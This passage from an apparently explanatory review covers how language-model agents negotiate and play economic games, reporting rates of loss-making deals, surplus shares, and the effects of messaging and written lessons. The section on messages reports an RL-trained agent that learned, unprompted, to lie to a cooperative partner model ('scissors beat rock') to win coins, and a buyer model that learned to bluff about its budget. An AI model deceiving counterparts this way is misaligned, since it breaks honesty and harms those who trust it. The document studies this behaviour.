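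Before training, the smaller model, with eight billion parameters, sold at a loss in 4% of these cases. Imitation reduced this to 0.5% or less. Reinforcement learning then reversed this improvement, and the rate rose to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini, which the model hadn't trained with.

The reward can't be the whole explanation, because the larger, 14-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward and sold at a loss in at most 0.25% of cases at every stage. Even the smaller model almost never overpaid as a buyer, which makes the comparison with Liu and colleagues less direct, since they trained only a buyer. A missing penalty seems dangerous mainly for a model that already has trouble recognising a bad deal.

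The two stages also had opposite effects on profitable negotiations. Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most tests. But when the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, it reached a deal in only 49% of the cases where one was possible, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning brought the deal rate back to 99%, and the model's share of the surplus fell back to about 40%, where it had started.

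#### Prompted negotiators

Models that receive instructions but no bargaining training are usually eager to agree. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their main experiment, pairs of identical models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. Some of these agreements were bad for one side, although the instructions told the models to reject any loss:

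| Models | Negotiations ending in a loss for one side |
|---|---|
| Flagship, such as GPT-5.2 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier, such as GPT-5 mini | 0.6% |
| Baseline, such as GPT-4o mini | 19.2% |

The baseline figure comes mostly from two older models that don't reason before answering, which had rates of 36% and 20%. The third baseline model does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. About four fifths of the losses that Liang and Xu examined came from buyers overestimating their revenue. Estimating revenue is harder than comparing a price with a known cost.

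Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar range among nine earlier models that negotiated over cars, electronics and houses. Buyers exceeded their budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, and sellers sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. Some budgets were too low for any profitable deal, which made these mistakes more likely. A milder failure occurred when budgets were high, with some buyers revealing their budget early and then agreeing to pay more than the listed retail price.

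A model that rarely makes bad deals on average can still make them often against a particular opponent. In tests of prompted models by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in an average of 2.3% of the cases where no profitable deal existed, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3, a tougher bargainer. As a seller, o3 made no such mistakes against any buyer. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's study also avoided losses, but their opponents were other prompted models that had not been trained to exploit them.

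Avoiding losses doesn't ensure a fair division either. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that prompted GPT-4o agents could earn about as much as people by making concessions that others were likely to accept, whereas people paid more attention to fairness. An agent that concedes easily may do badly against a partner that has learned to demand more, even if it does well with a cooperative one.

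### What agents do with messages

In Trust-and-Split, truthful messages let the agents give all the coins to whoever values them more. Piche and colleagues' ordinary learners told each other the truth about their hands, but then both claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because a greedy partner claims all the coins regardless of the message, so honest communication is poor evidence of cooperation.

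A learning agent can use messages to exploit a partner that acts on them. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that tended to cooperate. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit it. For example, when the agent held scissors and its partner held rock, the agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get most of them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

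The same method worked against GPT-5 nano, though only in a single run. Both models were set to reason very little before answering, and newer models might notice such a crude lie. The agent learned to deceive because doing so raised its reward, without any instruction to do it.

Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to bluff as well. In one negotiation with a budget of $56, it opened at $10 and later insisted it could pay no more than $30, and the seller gave in. The untrained model had opened at $50 for the same product and then agreed to pay its entire budget.

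Messages help more when the players' interests largely agree. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four prompted models from different developers play a stag hunt. The models never cooperated without communication, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send a single word before choosing. A player that intends to hunt stag does better if the others believe it will, so it has no reason to mislead them.

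The results were less clear in a ten-round game where players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. Messages raised the share of tokens that players contributed from 48% to 71%, but lowered their average payoff from 184 to 128. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, players that announced their cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers increased the return on contributions from 1.6 to 4 times the amount paid in, messages led to full contributions and slightly raised payoffs, from 458 to 480.

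### Learning to expect defection

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested whether practice in simpler games would help models in this contribution game. Some groups first played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player one, and then a contribution game without punishment, each for three rounds. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a strategic lesson based on what had happened, and the players received it in their next instructions.

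Practising on all the games lowered earnings in the final game to 154 tokens per player, 27% less than the 212 earned by groups that had not practised. Defection is the equilibrium in the short practice games, so the lessons suited those games. But the models then applied them to a longer game in which they could punish defectors. One model defected in the first round, reasoning that the others were bound to defect eventually. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined.

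A control experiment used the same sequence of games but replaced the written lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Pessimistic reasoning fell below 5%, and average earnings rose to 251, more than without any practice. The harm therefore came from the lessons rather than from playing the games.

These models' parameters never changed. The models learned only through lessons in their instructions, which someone who noticed the problem could delete. Reinforcement learning on games that reward defection might instill a similar expectation that would be harder to remove, but this experiment doesn't test that. Piche and colleagues' greedy agents, whose parameters did change, played only the kind of game they had trained on.
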